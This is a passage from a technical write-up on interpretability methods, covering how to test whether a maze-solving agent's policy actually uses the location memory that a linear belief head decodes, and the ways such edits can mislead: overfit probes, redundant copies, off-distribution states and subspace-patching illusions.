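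The next edit concerns an object the agent doesn't want, such as the pink one. The belief loss trained the head just as hard on this object, but the policy had little reward to gain from remembering it. Stepping on the pink object ends the episode, so its location matters when it blocks the way, though even then the agent will see it before stepping on it. Suppose two corridors lead to the blue object, one 8 moves long and the other 12, and the pink object is in the shorter one. An agent that has forgotten this might walk 3 moves in, see the pink object, walk back and take the long corridor, for a total of 18 moves. Remembering would have saved 6 moves, or 0.03 of reward, in a task where the agent can earn nearly 2.

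The researcher should edit the pink object's reported location in two ways. Moving it between two squares far from any route to the blue object should change the report but not the agent's path. This edit also serves as a control for the edit to the blue object, because it goes through the same head and can be the same size. Moving the pink object's reported location into the shorter corridor should send the agent down the longer one, if the policy uses that memory.

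| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Editing the blue object's location redirects the agent, and moving the pink object between irrelevant squares doesn't | The policy uses the information about the blue object that the head reads |
| The report changes to B but the agent goes to A, although a full copy sends it to B | The policy uses a different record of the blue object, or the edit missed the shared one |
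| Even a full copy doesn't send the agent to B | The agent isn't relying on its memory of the blue object |
| Editing the blue object's location redirects the agent, but it still enters the shorter corridor when the head reports the pink object there | The policy uses the memory of the blue object but not that of the pink one |
| Random edits redirect the agent about as often as the gradient edit | The edits are too large, or they disrupt the policy in general |

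Since Allchin's training runs differed so much, the test should cover all ten networks in a group and score each separately. It would also be worth repeating the test with belief-loss weights of 0.5, 2 and 5, and with a detached head. If the score rises with the weight and is lowest for the detached head, the belief loss probably helped make the policy and the head use the same record.

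## When an intervention gives the wrong answer

The maze test can mislead in two ways. The agent may ignore an edit even though it uses its memory of the blue object, or it may follow an edit that works through a mechanism it never uses on ordinary runs.

### Why an accurate probe can be a bad guide for edits

Emneby and colleagues found the first kind of error in their transformer, where edits along the most accurate probe barely changed the predictions. The weight formula behind this result follows from a short derivation.

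Describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal directions, which are uncorrelated over the data. The probe's squared error then splits into a separate problem for each direction. If z_j is example j's coordinate along one direction and f_j is the target, both with mean zero, the weight w on that direction minimises

Σ_j (w z_j − f_j)² + λw²

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σ_j z_j² + λ) = Σ_j z_j f_j. Dividing by the number of examples n gives

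w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Suppose the network uses one direction and ignores another that hardly varies but has a slight covariance with the target:

| Direction | Variance | Covariance | Weight with no penalty | Weight with λ/n = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.244 |
| Quiet and unused | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 10 | 0.01 |

With no penalty, the quiet direction still contributes little to the readout. Its typical coordinate of 0.01 times its weight of 10 adds 0.1, compared with 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 for the used direction. But the smallest edit that raises the readout by 1 is proportional to the weights, so it moves the activations by 0.1 along the quiet direction, ten times the standard deviation there, and by only 0.0025 along the used one. With the penalty, the smallest edit that raises the readout by 1 moves the activations by 4.1 along the used direction, about two standard deviations.

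Copying the component from a donor run doesn't solve the problem. If the donor is two standard deviations higher along both directions, copying its component along the unpenalised probe moves the state by 0.003 along the direction the agent uses, instead of by 4.

### A reference chosen by its effects

To judge their probes, Emneby and colleagues needed directions chosen for their effect on the output. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced. DAS rotates the activations with a matrix R, replaces a few of the rotated coordinates with a donor's, and rotates back:

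h′ = R⁻¹[(I − D)Rh + D R h_donor]

D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the coordinates to replace and zeros elsewhere. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the network's weights fixed, until the output after the swap matches the output the donor's value should produce. A belief over three states has two degrees of freedom, so Emneby and colleagues replaced two coordinates.

| Directions from | Decoding error | Error of the network's predictions after the edit | Variance along the directions | Angle to the DAS directions |
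|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised probe | 9.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.214 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.8° |
| Ridge probe | 4.0 × 10⁻³ | 0.00195 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 3.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.00188 | 9.7 | 0° |

The unpenalised probe had 91.5% of its squared weight on a single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. The ridge probe was trained only to decode, but Emneby and colleagues chose its penalty by trying a range and keeping the one whose edits worked best. Penalties larger than that made the edits worse.

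Testing the probes on new sequences would not have exposed the problem. The unpenalised probe's error on those sequences was 4.3 × 10⁻⁴, about a tenth of the ridge probe's, but its edits had no effect.

They found a similar pattern in Llama-2-7B, a language model, when they edited a person's birth year and measured the decade the model predicted. Edits along the unpenalised probe left the error at 13.7, the same as with no edit. The ridge probe reduced it to 7.1 and DAS to 6.4. In this case, testing on new data did give a warning, since the unpenalised probe's decoding error rose from 0.05 to 0.38.

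These results cover only two networks, both with regression probes, and neither is a recurrent agent. The derivation shows only that an unpenalised probe can go wrong, not that a penalised one will find what the network uses.

Training a belief head for only a short time can help keep it from putting a large weight on a quiet direction. In the two-direction example, plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 (on half the mean squared error) brings the weight on the used direction within 1% of 0.25 in ten steps. The weight on the quiet direction reaches only 0.1 after 1,000 steps, but 10 after a million. So training a head until its loss stops falling can make it worse for editing, even though it is the right choice for measuring accuracy.

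The most accurate head may therefore give the worst direction for editing the agent's state, so a failed edit doesn't show that the agent ignores the belief. A researcher can keep the accurate head for measuring reports and fit several heads with different penalties for edits. They can then choose the penalty on one set of mazes and test it on another.

DAS can also be used to run the test in reverse, by training an edit that sends the agent to square B and then checking whether the head reports B. If the report stays at A, the head probably reads a different record from the one the policy uses. If the report changes to B, the head may still read a different record, because the edit may have changed both. In the agent with memory (m, r), for example, m and r always agree, so DAS may learn to replace both even though the policy uses only m.

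### Several copies of the same record

An edit can also fail because the memory stores the location more than once. Suppose an agent goes right whenever m₁ + m₂ + m₃ is positive, and a sighting on the right sets all three to 1. Changing any one of them to −1 leaves the sum at 1, so testing them one at a time would suggest that the agent ignores each of them. Changing any two to −1 brings the sum to −1, and the agent goes left.

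*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of a language model's personas, found in a preliminary check that removing a single feature rarely changed the behaviour the researchers knew it was tied to. Other features may carry the same information, and the model can also derive it again from another position in the text.

The rest of a network can also respond to an edit. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) points out that when researchers remove attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between positions), later components partly compensate, by different amounts for different inputs. This compensation can hide what the removed heads do. The paper draws a parallel with zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song region disrupts their singing because it also upsets circuits further along, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover.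 The immediate effect of an edit can therefore overstate what a component does.

A researcher can look for copies of a belief in a maze agent by fitting a linear head to the recorded memories, removing the directions it reads, and fitting another head to what is left. Repeating this until no head beats the baselines gives a set of directions to edit together. If editing them together redirects the agent but editing them separately doesn't, the separate edits probably failed because the other copies were still intact.

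### States the network never reaches

Even a successful edit needs checking, because it can push activations outside their ordinary range. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, compared edited activations with ordinary ones and found this with all three of the common methods they tested, including DAS.

An edited state can fall outside the range of states the agent normally reaches, even if every number in it comes from an ordinary run. Suppose the states for one location fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the horizontal coordinate from a state at the right edge and the vertical coordinate from a state at the top gives a point √2 from the centre, outside the disc.

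Grant and colleagues work through a small network in which this matters. A state (a, b, c, d) feeds three units, each of which outputs zero if its sum is negative:

- unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2: b − 0.5
- unit 3: a + b − c − d

The network outputs A if any unit is positive and B otherwise. The average difference between its A states and B states is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), so adding this vector to a B state looks like a sensible way to turn it into an A state.

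| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| A state (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| B state (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B state (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B state, edited: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |

The edit produces the predicted answer, but it does so by activating unit 3, which is never active on an ordinary state. Averaging ordinary states can also give a misleading result. The midpoint of the two A states, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), leaves all three units at zero, so the network answers B.

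An unusual state doesn't undermine a claim about behaviour if it differs from ordinary states only in ways that later layers ignore. But an edit that seems harmless in one situation can produce an unexpected answer in another. When Grant and colleagues added a context input to their example, the edited state gave answer A when that input was below 0.75 and a third answer, C, when it was above. So it is worth testing an edit in many different mazes.

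A researcher can also check whether an edit activates units that are inactive on ordinary runs, and whether the edited state is much farther from its nearest ordinary states than those states are from each other. Grant and colleagues trained their edits to stay close to the average of ordinary states with the intended content. On an artificial task, this cut the distance between the distributions of edited and ordinary states from 0.032 to 0.007, and over 99% of edits still worked. They warn that a smaller distance makes hidden routes less likely but does not rule them out.

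Comparing an edit with one meant for a different target helps show whether the edit's content matters. Liu and Chen (2026) made this comparison in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, using a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two colliding objects. They changed an object's velocity with a single edit to four directions of the 192-number hidden state, then let the network predict 12 steps without further input. The velocity edits worked better than random edits and edits meant for another target. Edits to an object's position failed the specificity controls, which is a warning for belief heads because they report positions. The effect of the velocity edits also spread quickly to the rest of the hidden state, so the four directions could be used to change the network's prediction but were not a separate store for velocity.

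### The subspace-patching illusion

An edit can also combine a direction that records the right information but does nothing with one that affects the output but normally stays constant. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x. Its hidden state and output are

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first number records x, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second would change the output if it were nonzero, but it is always zero. The third carries x to the output.

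In a run with x = 1, we copy the component along (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes h₁ and h₂, from a donor run with x = 5. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. Copying h₃ from the donor would also have given an output of 5, but here h₃ is still 1.

This would be a false positive for a belief head. If the head reads h₁ and the policy acts on y, the edit changes both the report and the action, even though the policy never uses h₁ on ordinary runs. One clue is that the report changes only to 3, while the action changes as if x were 5.

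A linear head could pick up such a mixed direction by accident. Because h₂ is always zero, gradient descent without a weight penalty leaves the head's weight on h₂ at its random starting value. Refitting the head from several random starts would reveal this, because the effect of the edits would vary. The risk is greater for DAS, which learns whatever direction changes the output.

Makelov and colleagues found the problem in GPT-2 Small, a language model. The model had to supply the last word of a sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives a drink to someone. The right answer is "Mary". The researchers used DAS to find directions that carry the order of the names, then removed the part of each direction that has no effect on later computation. The scores measure how much each edit reduced the model's preference for the right name. A score of 100% means that the model has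 no preference on average.

| What they replaced | Inside one layer | In the activations that all layers share |
|---|---|---|
| The direction DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that point | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the layer, removing the ignored part from the edit eliminated most of its effect, and replacing the whole layer did nothing useful. If editing part of a layer works far better than replacing all of it, that is a strong sign of this problem. In the shared activations, all three edits had similar effects, so the direction there probably encodes the order of the names.

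Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such effects as facts about how networks represent information. They also point out that the direction inside the layer changed at most 4.2% of GPT-2's answers, and they count this as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a 46.7% shift is large for one of many components.

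Wu and colleagues also argue that the test can reject a good direction. In the three-number network, they kept only the part of h₃'s direction that the output weights don't ignore, and the edit gave 1.8 instead of 5. This is because they left that part at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, as in a standard edit, it gives 5. But the mixed direction then gives 5 too, because both directions reduce to the same line, (0, 2, 1), so removing the ignored part doesn't distinguish them in this network. Checking how much each part of an edit varies on ordinary runs is more useful. On those runs h₂ is always zero, so it can't have carried the agent's memory of a location.

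### Editing the action instead of the belief

If a belief about the blue object usually goes with a particular move, an edit to the belief may also write that move directly into the network. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, faced this problem when they gave six language models long sequences from hidden Markov models, in which an unseen state changes over time and affects which symbol appears next. Linear probes could decode the exact posterior over the unseen state. Editing this belief in the last third of the layers moved the language models' predictions towards those implied by the new belief, while inserting a random belief didn't.

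However, the probabilities of the next symbol are a linear function of the belief b:

p = bM

where each row of M lists the symbol probabilities for one unseen state. An edit to the belief therefore usually contains an edit to the prediction. To separate them, Balcells and colleagues moved the belief only along directions δ for which δM = 0, so the correct prediction for the next symbol stayed the same.

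One of their processes has three unseen states and two symbols. The first symbol has probability 0.01 in states 1 and 3, and 0.397 in state 2. Moving probability from state 1 to state 3 doesn't change the prediction for the next symbol, but it should change later predictions. If the first symbol appears, state 1 leads to state 2, where the probability of seeing that symbol again is 0.397, while state 3 leads to state 1, where it is 0.01.

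In the four Qwen and Llama models, later layers kept this kind of edit, particularly when the researchers made it in the second half of the network, but often undid edits made earlier. Random edits of the same size faded in a different pattern. The models therefore retain belief information beyond the next prediction, but Balcells and colleagues leave open whether it affects later predictions. Comparing the 0.397 with the 0.01 after such an edit would be one way to find out.

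The same idea works well in a maze where a corridor leads right to a fork, with square B up one branch and square C down the other. The agent remembers that the blue object is at B, and the researcher edits that memory to C before the agent enters the corridor. The agent should go right first to reach either square, so the edit shouldn't change its next move. If the agent turns towards C at the fork several steps later, before either square is in view, the edit must have changed something it remembered.

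### Several beliefs that fit the same memory

Even if editing a decoded belief works, the network may be using a simpler quantity that usually changes with it. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested several candidates in Qwen-3-1.7B, again with sequences from hidden Markov models. These included the exact belief; a bigram prediction, which uses only the last symbol; a "soft n-gram", which uses a weighted combination of the last few symbols; and a spectral estimate, built from how often pairs and triples of symbols occur.

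In one process, the unseen state changed slowly and the symbols were noisy, so a good prediction required a long history. The bigram prediction was easy to decode, but editing it had essentially no effect. In another, the last symbol was nearly enough to identify the state, and editing the bigram prediction worked almost as well as editing the exact belief. Editing the soft n-gram had the most consistent effect across the two processes.

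Dai and colleagues conclude that language models approximate the belief from a short window of recent symbols. Balcells and colleagues interpret their results as evidence of approximately Bayesian prediction. The two studies used different processes, and Balcells and colleagues used sequences about ten times as long, so both groups could be right about their own cases. Edits alone can't easily distinguish the two explanations, because a good short-window estimate usually changes when the exact belief does.

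Dai and colleagues also found cases where the belief was easy to decode, but replacing the whole activation at one position did not change the prediction. This happened in the first three layers of Qwen on the slow process, and in another model, OLMo-2-1B. In these cases, an edit at that position would have failed whatever direction it used.

For a maze agent, the simplest alternative to the exact posterior is a record of the last sighting. An edit from A to B changes both in the same way, but the earlier case in which the agent finds the pink object on the blue object's old square would distinguish them.

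### A checklist

| Symptom | Likely cause | Further test |
|---|---|---|
| The report changes but the action doesn't, and the edit lies mostly along directions that hardly vary on ordinary runs | The head puts too much weight on quiet directions | Fit heads with a range of penalties, choose one by its edits on separate mazes, and compare it with DAS |
| Separate edits fail, but copying the whole memory works | Redundant copies, or a record that the head doesn't read | Find further directions that encode the location and edit them together |
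| The report switches back within a few steps, with nothing new in view | Another copy restores the old location | Record the report at every step and edit all the copies |
| The edit works only when it is large, or only in some mazes | The edit creates a state the network never reaches | Look for units that are silent on ordinary runs, and use smaller edits or donor states |
| The edit has a much larger effect than copying everything at the same point | The edit activates a normally constant direction | Measure how much each part of the edit varies on ordinary runs, and refit the head from new random starts |
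| The next move changes, but later choices don't fit the new location | The edit changed the action directly | Use a maze with a fork, where the old and new locations call for the same first moves |
| Edits to two different candidate beliefs work equally well | The candidates usually change together | Use mazes where they call for different actions |
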